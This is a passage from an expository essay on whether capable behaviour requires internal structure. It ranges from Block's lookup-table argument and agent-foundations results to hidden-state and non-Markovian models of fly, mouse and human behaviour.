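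Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, so the example supports a form of behaviourism. Block's paper, published 24 years earlier, had already discussed two differences in behaviour that a critic might point to. One is that the machine knows nothing about events after its programmers finished work. Block compares it to a Robinson Crusoe who has missed the last 25 years of news and is no less intelligent for it. The other is that the table runs out at the end of the hour. Block points out that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test lasting 500 years. A critic could reply that people would go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, but a behaviourist is not entitled to that claim because it is about human mental mechanisms.

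McDermott attacks the fourth premise. He supposes that a computer program could model Aunt Bertha, the aunt Block's programmers might imitate, leaving aside her conscious experience. The program is a loop that reads a remark, updates a store of beliefs, replies and starts again. Compilers, which translate programs into a form that machines can run, often speed up a loop by "unrolling" it into several copies of the repeated step. Because the conversation lasts an hour and each turn has finitely many possible remarks, one could unroll this loop completely and work out every reply in advance, which would produce Block's table. No step in this conversion changes the program's behaviour, and McDermott sees no point at which it would stop being intelligent. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table.

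The argument also removes one of Block's reasons for crediting the programmers with the machine's intelligence, since a compiler could build the table without anyone thinking up a single reply. But Block does not rely on that reason. He says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its information processing would still be of the most elementary kind.

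The lack of a sharp boundary is weak evidence that nothing has changed, since removing grains of sand one at a time eventually turns a heap into something that isn't a heap. Unrolling changes when the work happens. The original program updates Aunt Bertha's beliefs after receiving a question, whereas the compiler has already done so for every possible question. McDermott's conclusion therefore depends on whether thinking can take place before the question it answers. Block would probably also reject the starting point, because he doubts that a computer that deduces someone's replies from a psychological theory is itself thinking, though he only sketches an argument for this.

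Pelczar holds input-output functionalism, the view that any system with the same input-output properties as a person's brain has the same mental properties. Pelczar therefore accepts that the computer full of spreadsheets would have a mind, a consequence that Block finds absurd.

### Whether agent-like behaviour needs agent-like structure

Researchers in agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical theories of agents, ask whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. This related question does not depend on the meaning of "intelligent". Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces it to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. An agent-like architecture could be defined as a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

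Garrabrant denied that a giant lookup table is directly a counterexample, even though it could match an agent's behaviour without modelling or searching for anything. Almost all tables of that size contain gibberish, and perhaps the only way to find a good one is to search with an agent-like process. The conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history or in whatever process brought it to our attention. Block's table would fit the conjecture, since a team of people wrote it. Allowing all three makes the conjecture more plausible but less informative about the device itself, because we can't predict how a table will behave on a new input just from knowing that there was an agent in its past.

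Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tries to locate the structure in the system. Altair starts with a class of policies and a class of environments that respond to them. Each policy is a state model that receives an observation, updates its internal state and acts. Altair would run every policy in every environment for a time t and keep the policies whose performance falls short of the ideal by at most ε. The environments must be varied because, if they were all mazes without loops, a policy with no interesting structure could always succeed by following the left-hand wall.

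Lookup tables can also pass this filter, so Altair adds a limit L on the length of a policy's description. The limit must be high enough to allow at least one genuine agent, which Altair provisionally takes to have a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. Altair hopes to find a function g such that every policy that passes the filter and fits within the limit has at least g(t, ε, L) "agent structure", on a scale where an ideal agent scores 1. Ideally, g would approach 1 as the running time grows and the performance gap shrinks.

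Altair says this is not yet even a conjecture, because most of the terms, including "agent structure", still lack definitions. Altair would find a disproof just as interesting. Dovetail adds that systems that performed well everywhere without being agents would be less dangerous than agents.

### What a short description rules out

The limit on length works because a table grows with the number of cases it covers, as the thermostat's history table did, while a program that computes the answers has a fixed length. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns this into a test. Suppose a box gives the right answer to N different questions, all the answers are different, and no answer is also one of the questions. A lookup table must then store 2N distinct entries. Even with the best possible code, each entry takes about log₂(2N) bits, so the table needs at least 2N log₂(2N) bits. If we know the program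 in the box is 10,000 bits long, 502 such answers are enough to show it is not a table, since a table would need at least 1,004 × log₂(1,004), or about 10,011, bits.

The test requires knowing the length of the program, so it is not purely behavioural. It also doesn't show that the box computes the function we had in mind, because it might compute another one that agrees on the questions we asked. Many programs combine calculation with lookup. For example, to square the last digit of any whole number, a program could find the digit by division and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. The post counts this as computing the function, because the program has a fixed length and is right for every input.

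If a function has more inputs than a table has rows, the table must eventually give a different answer from a program that computes the function. Where this happens depends on what the table does with an input it doesn't contain, such as returning an error. Structure therefore matters for predicting behaviour outside the tested range. But according to the post, there is little difference between computing the function and using a table that covers every possible input.

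### Good regulators

Some theorems appear to show that success alone implies internal structure. The best known is by Conant and Ashby, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). In their theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it minimises the outcome's entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and is no more complex than necessary. They proved that such a regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

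The good regulator theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. *Good regulator theorem* (2021) points out that the "model" is what reinforcement learning calls a policy. "Good" is also an odd standard, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would meet it, as *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains. Wentworth (2021) noticed in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof also assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system.

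Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, removes that last assumption. The regulator sees only an observation, which gives it partial information about the system, and the outcome may be partly random. Harwood proves that a good regulator still responds deterministically, and that it responds in the same way to any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the system's state. For example, if a red light and an amber light each mean that a valve is open with probability 0.8, a good regulator does the same thing for both. If a green light means that the probability is 0.3, the regulator may respond differently, but it doesn't have to.

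The proof relies on the fact that a mixture of two probability distributions has an entropy at least as high as the weighted average of their entropies. If two responses to an observation lead to different distributions of outcomes, choosing between them at random is worse than always using the better one. If they lead to the same distribution, randomising adds needless complexity. The same reasoning applies to a regulator that responds differently to red and amber.

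The regulator therefore behaves as if it worked out the probabilities and acted on them alone. Harwood stresses that the theorem describes the regulator's behaviour, not its structure, so a table with three rows, one for each light, would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only a single step, so it has no implications for memory. A commenter objected that real thermostats regulate temperature over time without modelling anything, and Harwood replied that the setting is a toy model with no direct use in building thermostats. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, similarly note that research on artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

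In control theory, the internal model principle is a result about a controller's structure. It says that a controller that reliably cancels an outside disturbance must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. But *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) says a complete version with the same guarantees exists only for linear systems whose rules do not change over time. Nonlinear systems need further assumptions.

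### Recovering a world model from a policy

"World model" has no settled meaning, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use the term to mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent's policy can recover such a model from it.

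The agent receives a goal and chooses actions based on the history. Goals can be sequences of up to n sub-goals, with alternatives joined by "or". For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must be deterministic and see the environment's full state.

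The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.7, but we don't know this. We give a robot the goal of either pressing the red button and then seeing the hatch open at most k times in ten pulls, or pressing the blue button and then seeing it open more than k times. The robot can't influence the hatch, so it does best by pressing the button for the more likely outcome. When k is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35 per cent, so the robot presses blue. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent, so it presses red. The switch shows that the hatch typically opens about seven times in ten pulls. Repeating this for each state, action and next state gives a complete model.

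The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

An agent that can handle 101 sub-goals in sequence and performs at least half as well as an optimal agent therefore reveals a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. For a rare event with a probability of 0.01, the possible error is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may contain very little information about rare events. In experiments, Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from agents that strongly violated the assumption of competence.

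*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomise, provided that a randomising agent has δ below one half. This condition is needed because, if the robot chose its button by tossing a coin, its chance of success would be one half whatever the lever did. That is always at least half of the best possible chance, yet we could learn nothing about the lever from the robot's choices.

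Agents that pursue only immediate results are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best for each immediate goal, not how likely that action is to work.

The theorem holds whatever the agent's architecture, so it applies to a lookup table with a row for every history and goal. We could recover a world model from such a table by looking up its responses to goals about levers and hatches, even though the table uses no model when it acts. The agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its policy determines one. This is important for understanding what capable behaviour requires, but it doesn't answer Garrabrant's question about architecture. Answering that would require adding a limit on length like Altair's or looking inside the agent.

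### Language models as tables of circuits

Large language models are too small to be tables of Block's kind. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, while a table would need an entry for each of McDermott's 10³⁶⁷ possible messages in a single turn. Writers who compare these models to lookup tables are using the term more loosely than Block does.

According to *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Under this theory, a task's rarity should predict failure better for models than for people. One test is to compare chess with "chmess", a version with slightly different rules. The prediction is useful only if we can measure similarity in advance. Otherwise, we could explain any success by saying that something in the data must have been similar enough.

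*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, posted in March 2026, compares the structure of a language model to a lookup table. It suggests that a model stores a huge number of short procedures, or circuits, in overlapping parameters and selects among them to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The circuits must be short because a model performs only a limited number of sequential steps per token. Its evidence is that models tend to try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to work out a new one. The post concludes that language models can be capable without having the structure of an agent, an outcome that Altair's limit on length was meant to make unlikely.

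The author presents much of this as speculation and admits not having worked out how it applies to models that write out long chains of reasoning. Commenters raised two objections. First, the author treats the single token passed from one step to the next, which carries about ten bits, as a bottleneck. But a later step can also read internal results that the model computed at earlier positions, so far more than ten bits carry over. Second, even if every circuit is shallow, a long enough chain of them can carry out almost any program, including one that plans.

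## The transition matrix of a fruit fly

Suppes's pigeons and Block's machine respond to inputs that somebody chooses for them. A fruit fly alone in a bare dish has few changing inputs, but it still walks, stops, cleans a wing and walks again. The simplest model in which the next action depends on what came before is a transition matrix, which gives the probability of each action given the previous one. Researchers can now use automatic video analysis to test whether the present action is enough to predict what follows.

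### From video to matrix

For *Predictability and hierarchy in Drosophila behavior* (2016), Berman, Bialek and Shaevitz filmed 59 male flies for an hour each, at 100 frames a second, in a nearly featureless round arena. Their software rotated and centred the images so that only posture mattered, then placed each moment on a two-dimensional map according to which body parts were moving and how fast. The flies kept returning to 117 small regions of the map. Each region corresponds to a stereotyped action that nobody had to define in advance, such as cleaning the right wing, extending the proboscis (the feeding tube) or walking with a particular gait.

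Once the video is a string of actions, counting the transitions between them gives the matrix. If flies cleaned the right wing 1,000 times and cleaned the left wing next on 300 of them, the entry for that pair would be 0.3. Berman and colleagues measured time in transitions, so an action never follows itself, however long it lasts. The flies made about 640,000 transitions, or roughly 10,800 each, to fill a matrix with 117 × 116 = 13,572 entries. Most of the large entries link similar actions; for example, grooming usually leads to grooming of a nearby body part.

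### Raising the matrix to a power

If the sequence of actions has the Markov property, the one-step matrix determines the probabilities for any number of steps. The matrix for τ steps is the one-step matrix raised to the power τ, P(τ) = P(1)^τ. We can also measure P(τ) directly by counting what flies were doing τ transitions after each action. If the measured matrix differs from P(1)^τ, the probabilities of future actions depend on more than the present action.

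A made-up fly with two states shows how memory fades in a Markov chain. Suppose the fly is either active or idle, and each second it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. If it is active now, it will be active in two seconds with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, since it could stay active throughout or switch twice. After τ seconds the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^τ. The advantage of knowing the starting state is multiplied each second by 0.8, which is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix. After ten seconds the probability is 0.55, close to the long-run average of 0.5. If active real flies were active again ten seconds later 70 per cent of the time, no Markov chain with these one-step probabilities could account for it.

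A matrix for 117 actions has 117 eigenvalues. One always equals 1 and corresponds to the long-run mix of actions. The next largest, λ₂, sets the slowest rate of forgetting. The decay time, after which about 37 per cent of that memory remains, is

t = −1 / ln λ₂.

Berman and colleagues found an average λ₂ of 0.953. Since ln 0.953 is −0.0481, this gives a decay time of 20.8 transitions. They report 29 because they calculated a decay time for each fly and then averaged them. The two methods give different results because decay time rises ever more steeply as λ₂ approaches 1. Eigenvalues of 0.930 and 0.976, for example, also average 0.953, but their decay times of 13.8 and 41.2 transitions average 27.5.

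On either figure, a Markov fly would have forgotten almost everything after 100 transitions. But the measured matrices for 100 and 1,000 transitions both still have a good deal of structure. Berman and colleagues shuffled the order of the actions to measure how large an eigenvalue a record of that length produces by chance. They also calculated the apparent rate of forgetting, −ln λ₂(τ) / τ, which is constant in a Markov chain. In the flies it fell nearly a hundredfold as τ increased, before the signal became indistinguishable from noise.

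They put 1,000 transitions at about 20 minutes, but at the average rate of 10,800 an hour, 1,000 transitions take only about five and a half minutes. Both times are far longer than the one-step matrix's reach of 29 transitions, or about ten seconds.

### Grouping actions by what they predict

Many of the 117 actions are nearly interchangeable as predictors. If cleaning the left wing and cleaning the right wing lead to the same mix of actions 100 transitions later, merging them loses no information about actions that far ahead. Berman and colleagues used the information bottleneck method to find groups that retain as much information as possible about a future action and as little as possible about the present one. This is similar to merging equivalent histories in the smallest state model, except that the method merges present actions and allows small losses of predictive information.

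They solved the problem separately for each number of groups from 2 to 25 and for many different lags. Finer groupings mostly subdivide the coarser groups, although the method doesn't require this. With six groups, the categories are roughly idling, slow movements, side-leg movements, movements of the front of the body, movements of the rear, and walking. Fine groups help predict the next few actions, while coarse groups are enough to predict behavior in the distant future.

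Berman and colleagues conclude that flies control their movements through a hierarchy. Their evidence for a hierarchy of predictions is strong, but the inference to a hierarchy of control is less certain because the experiment did not examine the nervous system.

The long memory remains even when the actions are sorted into only two groups. *Exploring a strongly non-Markovian animal behavior* (Alba, Berman and colleagues, 2020) uses the two groups that best preserve information from one action to the next. One group contains relatively rapid movements, and the other contains walking and idling. Although the method ignored longer lags, the resulting sequence of two symbols has measurable correlations out to about 1,000 transitions. A Markov chain on the same two groups has a decay time of about eight transitions.

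Alba and colleagues described these sequences with the Ising model from physics, in which neighbouring magnets tend to line up. In their version, each moment in the sequence is a magnet, and the pull between two moments depends on how far apart they are. The pull that best matched the flies was close to 1/τ², where τ is the number of transitions between the two moments, so a moment ten transitions away has about a hundredth of the influence of an adjacent one. With a single adjustable number, the model predicts the group at a given moment very well, but it uses the actions after that moment as well as those before it, so this accuracy doesn't show that it can forecast.

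### How much each step back adds

A matrix-power test can show that a Markov model fails, but it doesn't measure how much each part of the past contributes. Leighton and Lynn (2025), in *Decomposing Non-Markovian History Dependence*, provide such a measure. Let h₀ be our uncertainty about the next state, in bits, when we know nothing about the past. Let h₁ be the uncertainty when we know the last state, h₂ when we know the last two, and so on. Knowing more can never increase the average uncertainty, so the differences

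Iₖ = hₖ₋₁ − hₖ

are never negative. I₁ is what the last state contributes. I₂ is what the state before it adds once we know the last one, and so on. Together they add up to everything that the past reveals about the next state. In a Markov chain, every term after I₁ is zero.

Their most striking example uses the logical function exclusive or (XOR). A system is in state 0 or 1. Its next state is 1 if its last two states were different and 0 if they were the same. The system follows this rule 90 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Suppose the last state was 1. The next is probably 1 if the state before it was 0, and probably 0 if it was 1. In the long run both cases are equally common, so knowing only the last state doesn't help predict the next, and I₁ = 0. Knowing both states reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so I₂ = 0.53 bits. The one-step matrix has 0.5 in every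 entry, as it would for a fair coin. In Suppes's maze, too, the card and the last turn are useful only together.

Correlations would mislead an investigator here. The system's states are uncorrelated at lags of one or two steps, but its state matches the one three steps earlier 82 per cent of the time. The matrix-power test would therefore reject the Markov model at three steps, although the rule uses only the previous two states. Leighton and Lynn (2025), in *Tractable Model for Tunable Non-Markovian Dynamics*, study a system that picks a moment from its past at random and usually copies its state at that moment. Even when it can copy from any point in its past, its correlations can fade exponentially for a very long time, as they would in a simple Markov chain. An investigator could also make the opposite error, because some Markov processes have correlations that fade as slowly as those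 of the flies.

Leighton and Lynn applied their measure to recordings of 45 flies, each lasting several days. Estimating Iₖ takes a lot of data, because the number of possible pasts doubles with every step even with only two states. They therefore reduced the fly's behaviour to active or inactive, which let them look back about 20 steps. To look further back, they lengthened the steps by dividing each record into equal bins and keeping one random frame from each. With the longest bins, of 82 seconds, they could look back 12 steps, or about 16 minutes.

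At the original 100 frames a second, the fly looks almost perfectly Markovian, but mainly because it seldom changes state within a hundredth of a second, so its last state is nearly always a good prediction of the next. As the steps lengthen, the last state becomes less informative and the earlier ones add more. When the steps are very long, no past state is informative. For every order from 2 to 10, the amount that the earlier state adds peaks at a lag of about 7.4 seconds. The state two steps back therefore adds most when each step lasts about 3.7 seconds, and the state ten steps back adds most when each step lasts about 0.74 seconds.

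The pattern is much the same at different scales, apart from its overall strength. Once the steps are long enough, Iₖ falls roughly as k^−2.3, so doubling the number of steps back divides the added information by about five. Leighton and Lynn note that 7 seconds is close to estimates of working memory in flies and suggest that memory may produce the peak, but a match between two timescales is only weak evidence.

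### What carries the memory

Berman and colleagues call any memory beyond about 30 transitions "direct evidence for hidden states". Part of this inference is hard to avoid, because a past action can affect the next one only through something that still exists. If the present action does not carry the information, something else must, and in a bare arena that is probably something in the fly. But a long correlation in the data does not necessarily mean that past actions affect later ones. Even if a hidden state does carry the information, the correlation does not show whether that state is a mood, a memory or many small chemical changes.

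Some of the apparent memory might come from sorting movements into 117 actions. This discards details of posture, and lumping states together can make a Markov process look non-Markovian, as it did for the thermostat. *Using timescale as a state coordinate reveals the metastable geometry of behavior* (Kaur, Jain and Berman, 2026) tested this by starting from joint angles in 30 flies, without first defining any actions. It found four slow patterns of behaviour, which correspond closely to idling and slow movement, front-body movement, rear and wing movement, and walking. A fly's current pattern helped to predict its pattern more than 100 seconds later, whereas a Markov model fitted at one second lost this information by about 10 seconds. The discarded details of posture are therefore unlikely to explain all of the apparent memory.

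Fixed differences between individuals can also imitate memory. Imagine two flies with no memory that decide what to do each second by tossing a biased coin. One is active 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. If we pool their records, a fly that is active now is probably the first one, so it has a 68 per cent chance of being active in an hour, compared with an average of 50 per cent for the two flies. In *Long time scales, individual differences, and scale invariance in animal behavior*, Bialek and Shaevitz (2023) describe this as each individual having an infinite memory of its own identity.

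This objection barely weakens the 2016 result, because Berman and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for each fly before averaging. Bialek and Shaevitz also measured how much the same 59 flies differed, by comparing the time each fly spent on each action over windows of different lengths. Making the window ten times as long reduced the variance between flies by a factor of only about 2.3, whereas short memory should have produced a tenfold reduction. This pattern held for windows from a few seconds to an hour. By extrapolating to an infinitely long window, they estimated that lasting individual differences account for less than 1 per cent of the variance. Comparing only the flies' hourly averages would have overestimated the differences about fivefold. These flies came from an inbred laboratory stock, however, and wild flies may differ more.

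Drift is a more serious rival explanation. In *Fluctuating landscapes and heavy tails in animal behavior*, Costa, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) studied 12 *C. elegans* worms that alternated between fairly straight runs and bouts of turning. A Markov model with fixed probabilities reproduced correlations up to about 10 seconds, but not longer ones. The worms had no food, and over the 35-minute recording they gradually turned less and ran more. A model whose parameters changed over the recording reproduced the long correlations. In a mutant that does not adapt in this way, the unusually long bouts disappeared, which is good evidence that adaptation caused them.

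Nobody has done the equivalent experiment on the flies. Berman and colleagues kept the temperature steady and filmed only between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., which limits the effect of daily rhythms. But a fly could still grow hungry or settle down within the hour, and Bialek and Shaevitz's analysis cannot rule out such changes because it assumes that the statistics of behaviour stay constant.

The recordings that Leighton and Lynn used do contain drift. They come from *Capturing continuous, long timescale behavioral changes in Drosophila melanogaster postural data* (2025), for which McKenzie-Smith, Wolf and colleagues filmed flies until they died. The lights went on and off every 12 hours, the days were warmer than the nights, and the only food was sugar. Half the flies were dead by the fifth day, and the survivors became increasingly idle.

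Drift of this kind could contribute to the peak at 7 seconds. Suppose a fly has no memory beyond its present state but switches between active and idle more often by day than by night. A recent switch makes it more likely to be daytime, and so makes another switch more likely. Very short steps include too few switches to indicate the time of day, and when steps are much longer than a typical bout, the order of the states no longer shows how fast the fly is switching. The earlier states would therefore add the most information at an intermediate scale of seconds, even though the switching rate changes over hours.

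Leighton and Lynn ran a control: they shuffled each fly's record in time and discarded any result where the shuffled data still seemed to have memory. This guards against differences in the flies' overall activity, because shuffling preserves them. But shuffling removes drift along with every other pattern over time, so the control cannot detect drift. Repeating the analysis for each fly at a fixed time of day would be a better test.

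Drift challenges the idea that the animal moves back and forth among a fixed set of hidden states with constant probabilities, but not all drift is evidence against internal states. The flies in McKenzie-Smith and colleagues' recordings became more active in the hours before the lights came on, so they must have carried some information about the time. A worm that turns less as it gets hungrier has also changed internally.

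The remaining alternative is that there are too many hidden variables to list. *What do we mean by the dimensionality of behavior?* (Bialek, 2020) shows that in a simple model, one observed variable gives correlations that decay at a single rate, and adding a hidden variable gives a second rate. A power law, where correlations fade ever more slowly, has no finite set of rates, so it needs effectively infinitely many variables. Alba and colleagues likewise conclude that a model with hidden states could reproduce their inverse-square rule exactly only with effectively infinitely many states.

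This is compatible with the fly having an internal state, but it is evidence against a short list of states such as hungry, tired and alert. A mixture of many independent processes with different speeds would also produce a power law. Bialek and Shaevitz think simple mixtures are unlikely, because three different measures of correlation gave almost exactly the same exponent. But an hour of video is too short to distinguish an infinite range of timescales from a large finite one, so a model with a moderate number of hidden states might still be a good approximation.

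The most direct evidence for particular internal states comes from studying the animal's neurons. According to Caltech, a group of neurons in male flies, called pCd, stays active after the stimulus ends and may serve as a short-term memory of contact with a female, which helps the male decide whether to fight a rival. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, cite recent work on mice that found prefrontal cortex activity corresponding to the hidden states of a behavioural model. Neither finding identifies what carries the fly's memory across 1,000 transitions, but both show how researchers could look for it.

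### Where the matrix still works

Over a few seconds, a transition matrix can be a good model of behavior. *Dynamic structure of locomotor behavior in walking fruit flies* breaks walking down into elements that last for hundreds of milliseconds. Its model combines these elements in random sequences with limited memory, and accurately reproduces the sequences of individual flies for seconds or longer. In worms, Costa and colleagues got an approximately Markovian description by defining the state as the last 11 postures, which cover about two-thirds of a second.

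A transition matrix also captures the order of behaviour, which a list of action frequencies does not. Vastola and Rajan measure this as irreversibility, meaning how different a film of the animal would look if played backwards. A courting male fly typically turns towards the female, taps her, extends a wing and then sings, so the reversed film would look wrong. If every transition were as common as its reverse, nobody could tell which way the film was running. In a model of mouse behaviour with five hidden states, they found some irreversibility in every state, and about twice as much during social engagement as in the others.

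The matrix is also small, with 13,572 entries. A table that predicted a fly's next action from its last two would need 13,572 × 116, or about 1.6 million, entries, more than twice the number of transitions that Berman and colleagues observed. Using the last three actions would take about 183 million. A model with five hidden states, each with its own one-step matrix, would need only about 68,000 entries, plus a few more for the moves between hidden states.

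## Mouse and human choices in laboratory tasks

In a laboratory choice task, the experimenter sets and records every input, so researchers can fit different kinds of model to the same choices and see which predicts best. They usually score a model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln p over choices held out from fitting, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the subject made. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69.

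### Lapses

A psychometric function gives the probability of a response for each strength of stimulus. A standard example comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience laboratories. A mouse with its head held still sees a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turns a small wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earns water, and a wrong one brings a burst of noise and a one-second wait. Some patches have high contrast and others are hard to see. In *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, the laboratory modelled these choices with a logistic curve, which in its simplest form is

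P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wx)).

Here x is the contrast (negative when the patch is on the left), w is the weight the mouse gives it, and b is the mouse's general preference for one side. This is a reactive mapping, although the laboratory's full version also includes the outcome of the previous trial.

With a large enough w, the curve comes close to 0 and 1 at the ends, but trained mice still get some of the easiest trials wrong. The traditional remedy is to add two lapse rates:

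P(right) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + e^−(b + wx)).

The rate γ is the chance of choosing right when the patch is unmistakably on the left, and λ is the chance of the opposite error. Researchers often attribute lapses to inattention or clumsiness. The formula doesn't specify their cause, but it treats each lapse as independent of the one before.

An invented mouse with two states shows what this can hide. When it is engaged, it follows the patch. When it is biased, it chooses right 90 per cent of the time, whatever is on the screen. It is engaged on 80 per cent of trials. Its probabilities of choosing right are:

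| Patch | Engaged | Biased | Average over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong left | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| weak left | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| invisible | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| weak right | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| strong right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

The lapse formula gives exactly the last column if γ is 0.18, λ is 0.02 and the engaged column replaces the logistic curve. Counting how often the mouse chose right at each contrast could therefore never distinguish it from a mouse that is always engaged but lapses at random.

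The order of the errors distinguishes the two models. Suppose that biased spells last 20 trials on average and engaged spells last 80. On a strong-left trial, the lapse model predicts an error with probability 0.18, whatever happened before. The two-state mouse makes such an error only when it is biased, and it then has a 95 per cent chance of being biased on the next trial too. If that trial is also strong-left, the chance of another error is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. After a correct response on the first trial, the chance of an error on the second is 0.03. Knowing the outcome of the first trial therefore reduces the uncertainty about the second from 0.68 bits to 0.27.

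### Mice that switch between curves

Ashwood and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, looked for this pattern in 181,530 choices by 37 of the International Brain Laboratory's mice. They used a hidden Markov model in which each hidden state has its own logistic curve, and a transition matrix gives the probabilities of moving between states from one trial to the next. They inferred the states, the curves and the matrix by fitting the model to the choices.

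The model for these mice has three states. In the engaged state, choices depend heavily on the patch. In the other two, the mouse makes many mistakes because it tends to choose left in one and right in the other. States typically last for tens to hundreds of trials, and mice often switch several times in a session. If a state has probability A of continuing from one trial to the next, it lasts 1/(1 − A) trials on average, so an A of 0.98 gives 50 trials. In one example mouse, the lengths of the biased periods fitted this rule well. The engaged periods fitted less well, partly because the mouse stayed engaged for some entire 90-trial sessions.

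The three-state model predicted held-out choices better than a single curve with lapses, and simulations show one reason. The mice made more than five identical choices in a row 6,111 times. Ashwood and colleagues generated 100 artificial datasets from each model and counted these runs. None of the datasets from the lapse models had as many, even when the curve included the previous choice and whether it had earned a reward. Fifteen datasets from the three-state model did, so it was clearly better but still usually produced too few long runs.

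Slow drift is a rival explanation here, as it was for the flies. Ashwood and colleagues compared their model with one in which the weights of a single curve change gradually from trial to trial. Their three-state model predicted held-out choices better than the drift model for all 37 mice. A four-state model also beat the drift model for all 15 mice doing a different visual task. The fourth state was "win-stay", in which a mouse tends to repeat a choice that has just been rewarded. These sessions had a median of 683 trials, and the mice kept switching states well after the first 100, so the states do not merely reflect a slow warm-up.

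### What the hidden states stand for

In this model, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on what the mouse sees, what it does or what rewards it gets. The state carries information forward, but it is therefore not a record of past inputs. The model doesn't explain why the state changes.

Later work has looked for the causes. The experiments in *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* put mice on a running wheel and left about five seconds between trials, so that their arousal could range from drowsy to highly alert. Arousal and spontaneous movement predicted how performance changed. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* cites evidence that mice rely on different neural circuits in different states. These findings support real internal states better than a good fit to the choices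 alone does, because they use measurements that were not used to define the states.

*Diurnal rhythms of choice* provides weaker support. It models rats' choices by combining hidden states with an account of how evidence builds up during each decision. For every rat, the states overlapped with those from Ashwood's method more than expected by chance, and the two models predicted choices about equally well. However, both models assume that states are discrete, so their agreement does not test that assumption.

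Hidden states can also describe learning. *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning* applies a related model to more than 1.9 million trials from 134 mice as they learned the patch-and-wheel task. Nearly all the mice went through the same few distinct stages, apparently as they began to take account of different parts of the screen, but the time they spent in each stage varied greatly.

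### Memory in one to four numbers

Some tasks require an animal to remember what has happened. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) studied tasks in which the best option changes without warning. In the simplest task, two monkeys chose between two options. One gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, until the odds swapped.

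A recurrent neural network keeps a set of numbers from one trial to the next, updates them after each action and outcome, and uses them to give a probability for each action. It is a state model whose update rule and choice rule are learned from data instead of written by a psychologist. Ji-An and colleagues made the networks very small and fitted a separate one to each animal. They compared the networks with more than 30 standard models, including reinforcement learning, which keeps a running value for each option, and Bayesian inference, which keeps a degree of belief about which option is currently better.

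The networks needed two state variables to make their best predictions in the monkeys' task and in a task where rats' choices led to rewards through an intermediate step. They needed four in a harder version of the rats' task, which 17 mice performed. Larger networks did no better. A network with a given number of state variables also predicted choices better than every standard model with the same number. The improvement was consistent but sometimes small, and the networks had more parameters. A network with one or two units had 40 to 80, compared with 2 to 10 for a standard model.

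Fitting so many parameters takes a lot of data. A network needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from one animal before it outperformed the standard models. People in experiments seldom complete that many trials, so Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large network on data from all the participants, then trained a small network to imitate its predictions for one person. In three tasks with between 918 and 1,961 participants each, networks with 5 to 20 units fit human choices best.

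These counts estimate how many separate quantities the animal carries from trial to trial. Staddon thought even habituation in a worm would require at least two. Each quantity can take many values, so these are not counts of states. The counts would also mean little without some limit on the update rule, because a single number with unlimited decimal places could store an entire history. The networks use one fairly simple type of rule. When Ji-An and colleagues fitted them to simulated agents with a known number of variables, the best network had the same number of variables as the agent.

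When the network has only one state variable, a single graph can show everything it does. Let L = ln(P(left) / P(right)), which is positive when the animal prefers left, negative when it prefers right and zero when it is indifferent. The graph plots the change in L against L, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and outcome, to show how each experience alters preference. Where a curve crosses zero, that experience leaves the preference unchanged.

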